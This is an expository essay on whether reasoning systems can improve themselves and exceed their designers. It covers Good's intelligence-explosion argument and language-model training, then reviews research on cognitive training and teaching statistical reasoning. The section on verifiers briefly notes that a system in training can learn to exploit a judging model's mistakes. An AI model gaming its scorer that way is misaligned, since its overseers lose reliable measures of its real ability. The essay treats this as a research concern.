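# Limits of self-improvement in reasoning systems, and whether they can exceed their designers

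## What it means to improve one's own reasoning or to exceed a designer

A reasoning system is a person, a group or a computer program that draws conclusions or solves problems through intermediate steps. It improves itself when its own activity makes it better at this, as when a student practises, a research field adopts the controlled experiment, or a program trains on solutions it found. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have asked how far self-improvement can go, and whether a system can come to reason better than its builder. These questions were mostly speculative in the first decades of computing, but they became practical once companies began using AI systems to help build the next ones.

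A system's abilities are not always limited to those of its maker. The argument that they must be is that a maker can put into a system only what the maker already has, and that whatever the system does later must follow from what went in. But parents who play chess badly can raise children who beat them, because the children also learn from books, other opponents and the results of their games. Evolution produced human intelligence without having any intelligence or foresight. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers takes this as a reason to think that people could build machines with human-level intelligence, though he allows that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to copy. Even if people can't repeat what evolution did, it is a counterexample to the argument. Whether a particular system can exceed its maker depends on what improves in it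 and on what "exceed" means.

### Four things that can improve

Consider a person learning to multiply large numbers, for instance 4,997 by 5,003.

She can gain knowledge. If she has memorised the one-digit multiplication table, or knows that 5,000 squared is 25,000,000, she has less to work out.

She can also learn a better reasoning method, meaning a procedure for reaching conclusions that people can state and reuse. The crudest way to multiply 5,003 by 4,997 is to add up 5,003 copies of 4,997. Long multiplication takes only sixteen one-digit products and some adding and carrying. A third method rewrites the problem as (5,000 + 3)(5,000 − 3) and uses the identity (a + b)(a − b) = a² − b² to get 25,000,000 − 9, or 24,999,991. This method is much the fastest, but it helps only when one number is as far above a convenient number as the other is below it, while long multiplication works for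 any pair.

The cognitive capacity of a person multiplying in her head consists of fixed resources, such as how many partial products she can hold in mind and how quickly she takes each step. In a program, the counterparts are memory, speed and, for a neural network, size. She can also use outside resources, such as pencil and paper, an extra ten minutes or a calculator. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, recalls an early example of a machine in this role, M. H. A. Newman's 1946 suggestion that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper".

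A better score does not show whether a reasoner gained capacity, learned a better method or used an aid such as paper. Gains that depend on paper disappear when it is taken away, while a method stays with the learner. A method can also make up for limited capacity. Someone who cannot hold in mind the sixteen single-digit products needed to multiply 4,997 by 5,003 can easily get the same answer by subtracting 9 from 25,000,000. I. J. Good noticed something similar in chess, where many ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. A machine following such a routine may therefore look imaginative, even to its programmer.

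Some cases are hard to classify. Chalmers treats speed as independent of intelligence, so a system that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. That is reasonable for a multiplication with no deadline. Under a time limit, though, doubling the learner's speed lets her reach answers that she could not reach before, so any claim about improvement should state the time allowed. Tools are also hard to classify, because a person in a sophisticated enough environment might count as having an "extended mind" that includes the notebook or the computer. Chalmers classes technologically extended minds as artificial by stipulation.

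### Three senses of exceeding a designer

In the weakest sense, a machine exceeds its designer by doing better at one task. *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, February 1950) accepted that a chess-playing machine "might well defeat the program designer". Pocket calculators exceed their designers at arithmetic in the same uncontroversial sense. Good considered some such wins to be of little value. A machine could beat a grandmaster with an opening trap that somebody had stored in it, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, giving 1,440 essentially different starting positions, so that memorised openings would not help.

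A more demanding sense of exceeding a designer concerns judgement. A chess program typically searches possible moves and replies to some depth, then scores the resulting positions. If its designer wrote the scoring rules, the program may easily beat the designer by examining millions of positions, but it still assesses each one by the designer's rules. A fair comparison of judgement would have the designer and the program examine the same number of positions and see which chooses better moves. A program that wins under that condition has an ability its designer lacks, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby asked in the early 1950s where such an ability could come from.

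The strongest sense is Good's "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the argument about runaway improvement relies on this sense. It is also a higher standard than exceeding one's own designer, who may be quite ordinary at most things.

Whether a system exceeds its designer also depends on who counts as the designer. For an early chess program it was one person. For a large AI system it is a team, which relies on the mathematics, hardware and training text that a whole civilisation supplied. An engineer may know less medicine than the model they helped to build, because doctors wrote part of the training text. To exceed the civilisation, a system has to produce something that nobody had, and this has happened on particular problems. *Recursive Self-Improvement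 in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic scorer keeps the good ones. FunSearch found new constructions for the cap set problem, which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line.

A system's designers can include machines as well. By May 2026, according to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged. If so, the current Claude is partly the designer of the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that improvement can come from AI agents, people, automatic scorers and computers working together, with no single program rewriting itself. A claim that such a system improved itself should specify where people were involved and what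 they did.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version of 1965 is the one that later writers discuss. Its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. (Definition)
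2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (Empirical)
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person can. (Empirical, in so far as design takes more than thought)
4. The same holds at each later step: a more intelligent machine can design one more intelligent still. (Empirical)
5. So if people build one ultraintelligent machine, a series of ever better machines can follow, and human intelligence falls far behind. (Conclusion)

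Good inferred that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations, including Chalmers's, omit that condition. Good offered little evidence that such a machine was within reach. He guessed that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human intellect could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the cost, and Chalmers reports that Good expected one by 2000.

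Designing a machine takes more than thought, because designers also run experiments, wait for results and pay for equipment. A better thinker may choose better experiments and still have to wait as long for each one. If design required only thought, step 3 would follow from the definition and there would be nothing to test.

Chalmers's argument makes step 4 more plausible than it first appears. If a machine is better than people at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, but it doesn't establish how much more intelligent each one will be. For that, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent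 systems.

He lists several ways in which the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, it may not correlate closely with skill at design, or returns may diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, one generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the next gains only 5 percent, the one after that 2.5 percent, and so on by halves. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but the series never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21). With a steady gain of 10 percent per generation, the forty-ninth machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Good's conclusion needs something like the steady case, and which case is closer to reality is a question for models of growth.

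These sums make sense only if intelligence has a scale on which "10 percent more" means something. Chalmers concedes that an explosion on one scale can disappear on another, such as a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence. He also restates the argument without a single quantity called intelligence. This version needs an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write better programming systems. It also needs a link between that ability and whatever else one cares about, such as doing science. The link has to be shown case by case, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for science than for happiness. This version is easier to test because researchers can measure programming skill in existing machines.

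### How a language model is made

The machines in question today are mostly language models. Developers start with pretraining, in which a neural network processes a very large body of text and predicts each next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual text more probable. The trained network can continue almost any kind of text, and it has absorbed much of the knowledge and many of the reasoning methods recorded in the text. Developers increasingly look for gains in the next stage, post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. A central part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of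 text that scored well. When a computer can check the answers automatically, as it often can in mathematics and programming, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes to RLVR much of the jump in ability that users noticed in early 2025. Lastly, developers turn the model into an agent by placing it in a loop where it can run code, search files, see the results and act again. Chen and colleagues call everything around the model, including its instructions, tools and stored memory, the harness. The harness is like the learner's pencil and paper, and both developers and the agent can improve it without changing the weights.

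### Bounded and open-ended self-improvement

Both the training and the agent's later work depend on a way to tell better answers from worse ones. Broadly, a verifier is anything that scores a candidate answer, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests, the result of a game, or another model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues use the word only for scorers that carry a guarantee, and they rank the signals by reliability. A sound proof checker accepts no false proofs. Software tests are reliable only for what they test. A judging model is limited by its own competence, and a system in training can learn to exploit its mistakes. A model's confidence in its own answer ranks last. In their reading of the literature, demonstrated improvement follows this ranking, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

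In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside verifier. For example, a learner who checks her multiplication with a calculator can change her methods as often as she likes and use the calculator to see whether each change helped. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes how it improves and the criteria for judging improvement. Suppose the learner decides that an answer within one percent is good enough, and rebuilds her practice around quick estimates. That may be a real advance for an engineer making rough plans, but it may also be a way of excusing errors. She can't use the new standard to tell which, because she passes it either way, so somebody has to judge the standard itself.

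One case falls between these two, and the definitions handle it badly. Suppose the learner finds a better way to study, so that she improves faster each month, while the calculator remains the test. Her improvement is recursive because it makes her better at producing the next improvement, but it is still measured against a fixed external standard. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of recursion to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it to mean a growing capacity to improve rather than better performance at a task. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A system may revise an answer and keep nothing, or it may carry a change into later work, but the paper calls development recursive only when it alters the procedures that generate, judge or admit future changes.

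Whether an existing system counts as self-improving can depend on what one includes in the system. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. It counts FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve only as precursors, because their outer rules for proposing and selecting programs stay largely fixed. Chen and colleagues recount that AlphaEvolve also found faster routines for multiplying matrices, which went into the infrastructure Google uses to develop AI. AlphaEvolve therefore did not change its own way of improving, but if the system includes Google, it did make later improvements take somewhat less computing time.

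Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* instead defines recursive self-improvement by autonomy, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. In 2026 the company wrote, "We are not there yet". Someone who uses Yudkowsky's sense can say the process has begun wherever AI speeds up AI research, without disagreeing with Anthropic about any fact.

Most published work is much more modest than either. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they reviewed study bounded improvement, usually with an automatic score and people who audit the results. *CARE* (2026), a system for customer-service agents, is typical. It reviews past conversations, traces errors to their causes and retrains its models automatically, but a new version reaches customers only after passing evaluation and deployment checks.

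## Practising mental tasks and how far the gains carry over

The simplest way to try to improve one's own reasoning is to practise. Suppose the learner who multiplied 4,997 by 5,003 does a hundred such sums a day for a month. She will get faster at multiplying, but it is less clear whether she will get better at division, algebra, or working out who is lying in a detective story. Psychologists call it "transfer" when gains carry over to other tasks. Near transfer is improvement at tasks closely related to the practised one, and far transfer is improvement at tasks that have little in common with it. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the examples of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) or at Chinese (far). They admit that some cases are ambiguous, but most are easy to place.

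Far transfer is roughly a test of whether practice changes cognitive capacity. If a month of multiplication practice increased how many things a learner can hold in mind, she should improve at every task that requires doing so. If it only gave her knowledge and methods for multiplying, she should improve only where these apply.

### Shared elements

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. Multiplication shares the multiplication table with long division but has almost nothing in common with detective stories. Sala and Gobet (2017) explain in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that this common-elements theory predicts frequent near transfer, between similar tasks, and rare far transfer, between dissimilar ones.

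Research on chess fits the theory. A chess master recognises tens of thousands of meaningful configurations of pieces, but this knowledge is of little use away from the board. However, chess players score higher than non-players on tests of overall cognitive ability. According to Sala and Gobet, the difference is about half a standard deviation, which is seven or eight points on the usual IQ scale. Perhaps chess made them cleverer, or perhaps clever people are more likely to take up chess and stick with it. Comparing players with non-players can't separate these explanations, so experimenters have to assign people to training at random.

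### Working-memory training and the choice of control group

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it, such as the partial products in a mental multiplication. It predicts success at school and at work, so it was a natural target for training. One common exercise is the n-back task, in which the participant follows a sequence of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one *n* steps earlier. The value of *n* increases as the participant improves.

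In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people who trained on a working-memory task also improved on Raven's Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. It is a standard measure of fluid intelligence, or *Gf*, the ability to solve new problems. They concluded that "it is possible to improve *Gf* without practicing the testing tasks themselves". This would have been the most useful kind of far transfer, and the report encouraged much further research and a large brain-training industry.

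Sala and Gobet pooled the experiments on children and young adolescents in three meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. At first sight all three kinds of training worked. Measured in standard deviations, the trained children's average advantage over the control groups was 0.34 for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training. But for music and working memory, where there were enough studies to compare, the advantage depended heavily on what the control group had been doing:

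| Training and outcome | Advantage over passive controls | Advantage over active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music, far transfer | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, far transfer | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, near transfer to other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

A passive control group takes the same tests before and after but does no activity in between. This controls for the benefit of having seen the test before, but not for other differences between the groups, such as the excitement of a new activity or the expectation of doing better. A child who has spent weeks on "brain training" may try harder at the second test. An active control group spends the same weeks on another activity, so its members can have similar expectations, and any remaining difference is more likely to come from the training. For chess, only one study in the 2017 meta-analysis had an active control group, and it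 found an advantage of 0.10.

The near-transfer results count against the possibility that an active control group hides a real benefit of training because its own activity exercises the same capacity. If the control activities had enlarged working memory, the trainees' advantage on memory tasks should have shrunk as well, but it hardly changed.

Studies also differ in how mentally demanding their active control tasks are. Gobet and Sala describe a laboratory in Padua that found medium to large benefits in nearly all of its studies of one working-memory programme for older adults. Its control participants often filled in biographical questionnaires, which would not be expected to improve cognition. When another study compared the same programme with a demanding visual-search exercise, it found a small near-transfer effect and no far transfer.

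Researchers disagree about how much the type of control group matters. In 2020 Jacky Au and colleagues analysed earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between passive and active groups. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near-transfer outcomes with far-transfer ones. Since the type of control group makes little difference to near transfer, mixing the two would dilute any difference in far transfer. I think the reply is right on this point, but the gain is small either way. Even if we take the comparison with passive groups at face value, working-memory training raised children's scores by 0.18 standard deviations, or less than three IQ points.

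Gobet and Sala also report a second-order meta-analysis, which combined 14 meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The training included working-memory tasks, video games, music, chess and exergames (video games that involve physical exercise). The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only studies with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. Near-transfer effects remained after the same steps. Gobet and Sala did much of the underlying research themselves, and some of the corrected averages come from very few samples, such as three for chess. The working-memory result is firmer because it draws on 27 samples of adults alone.

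Sports coaches have bought similar products hoping to improve play on the field. Fransen (2024), in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, describes a study in which nine footballers trained with a commercial device and seven served as active controls. Coaches rated the trained players' passing as more accurate afterwards, but not their dribbling or shooting. With so few players and three skills to compare, one favourable result is weak evidence.

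### The ACTIVE trial

ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) was larger and longer than most training experiments. In 1998 and 1999 its researchers randomly assigned 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over to one of three kinds of training or to a control group that received none. Training took ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. The memory group learned strategies for recalling lists and stories, such as sorting words into categories. The reasoning group learned to find the pattern in a series of letters or numbers, or in practical material such as a schedule for taking medicine. The speed group practised identifying an object in the centre of a screen while locating another near the edge, with less and less time to look. Some participants also had booster sessions 11 and 35 months later.

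Each kind of training improved the ability it targeted. The table gives the advantage over the control group in standard deviations. The ten-year figures come from *Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial on Cognition* (Rebok, Ball and colleagues, 2014).

| Training | Right after training | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.06 (not significant) |
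| Reasoning | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Speed | 1.46 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Some ten hours of teaching, with a few boosters for some participants, made a measurable difference a decade later, which is impressive, although only 44 percent of participants were still in the study. But the gains were narrow. Right after training, none of the three groups (reasoning, memory and speed) was better than the control group at the two skills it hadn't been trained in. All six differences were smaller than 0.05. Even the reasoning group improved at finding patterns in letters and words, which is close to what it had practised.

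The evidence on everyday life is mixed. After ten years, all three trained groups reported less difficulty than the control group with tasks such as cooking, shopping and managing money. Rebok and colleagues call this the first demonstration that such training carries over to daily function in the long term, but there are reasons to doubt it. The control group had no contact with trainers, so the trained groups may have rated themselves more favourably because they expected the training to help. The memory group reported at least as much benefit as the others, even though its memory was no longer better than the control group's. Training also made no difference when researchers tested people on everyday problems and timed them at everyday tasks.

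Driving records are also weak evidence of far transfer. Participants who had speed or reasoning training caused fewer collisions over the following six years, but according to *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults*, they were also in more collisions that were not their fault, and there was no overall benefit.

Jones, Marsiske and colleagues (2013), in *The ACTIVE Cognitive Training Interventions and Trajectories of Performance Among Older Adults*, found that reasoning training slowed age-related change over five years, while memory and speed training did not. Reasoning training may have preserved some capacity, or people may have kept using the strategies they had learned, which would help them on the tests as they aged. Some of ACTIVE's own researchers are cautious about transfer in general. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), in *Novel Findings Two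 Decades Following Cognitive Training*, write that cognitive training usually fails to carry over to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

### Dementia diagnoses twenty years later

In February 2026 Norma Coe and colleagues published an analysis of Medicare claims from 1999 to 2019 for 2,021 of the participants. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026), 105 of the 264 people who had speed training with boosters received a dementia diagnosis (40 percent), compared with 239 of the 491 in the control group (49 percent). After accounting for the timing of diagnoses, the rate was 25 percent lower in the speed-training group with boosters than in the control group. No other group differed significantly from the controls.

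Statisticians were less impressed by the result than journalists were. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, Baptiste Leurent of University College London points out that the trial randomised people to three kinds of training or a control group, and none of the trained groups as a whole had significantly fewer diagnoses than the controls. The positive result appeared only after the researchers divided each trained group by whether its members had boosters. Only people who had completed at least eight of the ten original sessions were eligible for boosters, which probably excluded some who were already in poor health. The control group was not filtered in this way. Dividing the groups also produced six comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons. If there were no real effects and the comparisons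 were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶). The plausible range for the reduction was also wide, from 5 to 41 percent.

The effect may still be real. An earlier analysis of the same trial, after ten years, also found fewer cases of dementia in the speed group, though it followed the same people and so is not an independent replication. But even a real effect would not show that the training improved anyone's reasoning. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes the exercise as rapid object detection, and nobody yet knows how it would delay dementia. Speed training had not raised scores on the reasoning tests, and reasoning training did not significantly reduce diagnoses. Someone who avoids dementia will keep reasoning ability she would otherwise have lost by 85, but she may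 reason no better than she did at 70.

### Schooling

School is a harder case for sceptics about transfer, because it lasts for years and covers many subjects. People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but children who score well also tend to stay at school longer. Researchers try to separate these two effects in three main ways. Some studies compare people who had similar scores as children but then had different amounts of schooling. Others compare people who left school before and after a law raised the leaving age. A third group compares children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are nearly the same age but a school year apart. These studies generally find that extra schooling raises scores.

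Researchers dispute whether schooling raises general ability or only a collection of specific skills. Intelligence tests commonly include vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach directly, and schools also give children practice at sitting still and answering questions on paper. If schooling raised general ability, scores should improve on all parts of a test, including puzzles unlike anything in the curriculum, and should improve most on the parts that depend most on general ability. If it raised only specific skills, some parts should improve and others not. A rise in the total score is compatible with either. The common-elements theory would also predict such a rise, because a broad education shares elements with many tasks, so twelve years of near transfer in a dozen subjects could look much like far transfer.

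### What practice changes

Gobet and Sala describe an experiment in which participants did better at the n-back task, a working-memory exercise, when the experimenters told them to use a visualisation strategy. A follow-up study found that the strategy also helped with new versions of the n-back task, but not with working-memory tasks that had a different structure. People seem to have learned a method rather than gained a larger working memory, which would have helped with the other tasks as well.

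Defenders of cognitive training have a serious objection to general conclusions drawn from averages. In 2019 a group of 48 researchers led by Shawn Green argued that each training programme will have its own pattern of effects. On this view, an average of zero might hide a few programmes that work among many that don't, just as you would learn little about aspirin from the average effect of all the pills in a pharmacy.

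Gobet and Sala answer that this claim can be tested, because if some programmes worked and others didn't, their results should vary by more than chance would produce. To show how much variation chance can produce, they borrow an example from a textbook on meta-analysis, in which a computer simulated 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to one's employer. The computer generated every result from the same true correlation of 0.33, using small samples, and assigned the organisations' sizes at random. The resulting correlations ran from −0.10 to 0.56, and significant results were more common in large organisations than in small ones, a pattern that could be mistaken for an effect of size. In the second-order meta-analysis, the averages for the different kinds of training varied by no more than expected from sampling error.

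The same reasoning applies to the suggestion that training helps only some people. If it helped some and left the rest unchanged, the average effect would be above zero. For the average to be exactly zero, the training would have to make other people worse, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

This is a good answer for the programmes that researchers have tested, but far transfer might still come from a programme that nobody has tried, or from one that lasts years instead of weeks. Some kinds of training have only a handful of samples, so a modest difference between programmes could also go unnoticed. Still, after two decades of attempts, the burden of proof is on those who expect far transfer to show it against a properly active control group.

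So the learner's month of sums probably gives her faster recall of products, a few shortcuts and a better sense of when to use them, while the number of partial products she can hold in mind stays about the same. An engineer can add memory to a computer, but nobody has found an exercise that does the same for a person. If the gains from practice are mostly knowledge and methods, how far they carry over should depend on how widely the methods apply. Rules of inference apply to almost any subject, while long multiplication applies only to numbers, so teaching such rules might succeed where brain training has not.

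## Teaching people rules of reasoning

Instruction gives the learner an explicit rule, often in a few minutes, whereas practice leaves her to pick up what she can from repetition. But she still has to recognize when the rule applies to an everyday problem, without anyone pointing it out, and then use it correctly. Most of the difficulty in teaching people to reason is in getting them to recognize when a rule applies.

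### A second exam score

Suppose a class averages 60 marks on an exam. One student gets 90, her teacher praises her, and she gets 81 on the next exam. Another student gets 30, the teacher tells him off, and he then gets 39. The teacher may well conclude that praise makes students complacent and that scolding works.

There is a duller explanation. A mark depends partly on how well the student knows the subject and partly on luck, such as which questions came up. The students who get 90 are mostly good students who also had a lucky day, and on the next exam their luck will probably be more ordinary. Their marks will therefore tend to fall back towards the class average, while the lowest marks will tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the two exams have the same average and the same spread of marks, the usual prediction is

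predicted second mark = 60 + r × (first mark − 60)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of marks. It is 0 if marks are pure luck and 1 if luck plays no part. With r = 0.7, the formula predicts 81 for the first student and 39 for the second. A teacher who knew the rule would have expected both marks before praising or scolding anybody. The effect also runs backwards in time, since students who got 90 on the second exam will have averaged about 81 on the first, and praise can't explain that.

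The formula does not determine which average the teacher should use. If the first student has scored about 90 on each of her last ten exams, her own average is a better guide than the class average, and predicting 81 would be a mistake.

People reason this way without lessons, but only about some things. According to Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, they are more likely to do so when it is clear how a sample arises, when chance plainly plays a role, or when their culture treats the events as a matter for statistics. A lottery meets all three conditions, while a disappointing second visit to a restaurant meets none of them well, although it may be an example of the same phenomenon as the exam marks.

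### Twenty-five minutes on the law of large numbers

The law of large numbers is the rule that larger random samples tend to be closer to the population they were drawn from. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether a short lesson on this law would change how people think about ordinary events. Their first experiment involved 347 adults and high school students from suburban New Jersey. One group read four pages about sampling, then watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn to see how far each sample strayed from the true mix of 70 percent blue and 30 percent red. A second group read three everyday problems with worked answers. A third did both, a fourth read only a one-sentence statement of the law with a brief example, and a control group had no training.

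Everyone then wrote answers to 15 problems that the law applied to. In one of them, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. Coders who did not know which training each person had received judged whether each answer used any statistical idea and, if so, whether it used the idea well.

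| Training | Answers that were statistical | Share of these that were good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence statement | 44% | 58% |
| Rule and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% |

Good statistical answers roughly doubled as a share of all answers, from 23 percent with no training to 46 percent with both kinds of training. These shares come from multiplying the two columns.

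Training raised the share of statistical answers by similar amounts for all three types of problem, even though all the worked examples were about measurable things such as sport and grades. Across the five groups, people gave statistical answers to 75 percent of the problems in which chance was obvious, 48 percent of those about measurable things, and 33 percent of those about matters of taste, such as choosing a college. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, each group studied examples of a different type, and no group did better on the type it had studied. When people did think statistically, they did so about equally well on every type, so the types differed mainly in how often people noticed that the rule applied.

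Fong and colleagues also checked whether training made people too quick to criticize small samples. They looked at seven questions where it would be wrong to complain that the sample was too small. On three of these, about 16 percent of trained participants complained anyway, compared with about 10 percent of untrained ones. On the other four, training made no noticeable difference.

The main weakness is that people took the test straight after the lesson, and the test booklet suggested that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. People don't get that hint in ordinary life. The hint can't explain the whole effect, though, because people who got only the one-sentence statement, with encouragement to use it, hardly improved.

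Fong and colleagues therefore ran a disguised test. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, half in the first week of term and half in the last, supposedly to survey students' opinions on sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. This is regression to the mean again, since a player wins the award after an exceptional year. The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16 percent at the start of term to 37 percent at the end. On a question about why the top batting average after two weeks is higher than anyone keeps up all season, it rose from 50 to 70 percent.

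This is better evidence that the rule carries over outside the classroom, although most students still explained the rookie's decline in some other way after a term of statistics. The course made no difference to answers to two other questions in the survey, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why. Baseball is also a favourable case because fans hear statistics mentioned with it all the time, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Is Rationality Teachable?*, a review of such research posted on the forum LessWrong in about 2011.

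Experts do much better on less favourable questions. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* describes a woman who is usually disappointed when she returns to a restaurant where she had an excellent meal. Scientists with doctorates nearly always explain this statistically. When Fong and colleagues asked a similar question, about 80 percent of doctoral-level scientists gave a statistical explanation, compared with 5 percent of undergraduates who had never studied statistics. However, the scientists may have been cleverer to begin with. To separate the effect of training from that of ability, researchers have to follow the same people as they learn.

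### What graduate students learn

In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested Michigan graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on arrival and again at the start of their third year. Some questions were about statistics, and others were about the design of comparisons. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by announcing that crime has fallen 12 percent since he took office, and the student has to choose the fact that would most weaken this claim. The correct answer is that crime fell 18 percent in the two most similar cities nearby.

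Another set of questions tested conditional reasoning, which uses rules of the form "if p, then q". In the best-known example, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Few people get this right. They do much better on a problem with the same structure in which a health official checks that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera inoculation. The official must check the passengers who are entering and the forms that list no cholera inoculation.

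Over two years, the psychology and medical students improved substantially at statistics and comparisons, while the law and chemistry students did not. The law, medical and psychology students also improved at conditional reasoning, but the chemistry students did not. Every group gained slightly in verbal reasoning. Taking the test twice does not explain the gains, because 129 other medical students who took it twice within about six weeks scored no higher the second time on these kinds of reasoning.

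The pattern matches what each subject teaches. Psychology students learn to worry about control groups and small samples. Medical students hear constantly about false positives and uncertain diagnoses. Law students practice reasoning about permissions and obligations, which have the same structure as the cholera problem. Chemistry students, in their first years, mostly study causes that reliably produce their effects. Students choose their subjects, and those who choose psychology may have been readier to learn this kind of reasoning. But the groups that Lehman and colleagues followed started with similar scores in statistical and conditional reasoning.

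A smaller study at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared first-year students with third-year students. The figures are percentages of correct answers, adjusted for differences in admission scores.

| Students | Statistics and comparisons, first year → third year | Conditional reasoning, first year → third year |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social-science branches | 40.5 → 64.2 | 32.7 → 51.6 |
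| Psychology, natural-science branches | 47.4 → 36.1 | 53.3 → 36.1 |
| Chemistry | 29.0 → 33.8 | 39.3 → 31.3 |

The declines are not statistically significant, and the natural-science branches of psychology had only 17 students. If the difference between the two kinds of psychologist is real, it is informative because both learn the same statistical rules. Lehman and colleagues suggest that students of social psychology or personality, unlike students of physiology, apply those rules every day to events like those in ordinary life.

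Lehman and colleagues also describe experiments by Patricia Cheng and others in which a whole course in formal logic failed to improve people's answers to problems like Wason's, but brief instruction in how obligations work did. A lesson can therefore be too abstract. "If p, then q" covers more cases than "if you do this, you must first do that", but people apparently find the second far easier to recognise in a real problem.

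### Reasons for the other side

Disagreements about politics or personal decisions seldom depend on one formal rule. People have to think of considerations on both sides, and mostly they don't. In *Learning to reason*, Perkins (2019) asked whether they lack the cognitive capacity or don't use what they have. One of the questions in his experiments, about a freeze on nuclear weapons, suggests that the experiments are much older than the publication. Participants wrote their thoughts on such an issue, and judges counted the arguments for the writer's own side and for the other side.

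In earlier work, Perkins had found that a year of ordinary education added about a tenth of an argument. Some programmes he expected to help did little to increase the number of arguments students gave for the opposing side. High school students who took a debate class for two semesters gained one argument for their own side and none for the other, although their teachers stressed both. First-year law students showed no significant gain for either side.

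Perkins and his colleagues then taught a short course of 16 lessons to 37 students in three high schools. The lessons taught students to give many reasons, including reasons against their own view, and to check whether each reason was true and relevant and whether the set was complete. Afterwards the students gave an average of 2.3 arguments for the other side, up from 1.2, which was a large change for four weeks' work. However, the test measured exactly what the lessons had practised, soon after they ended, and Perkins had no matched group that took the tests without any course.

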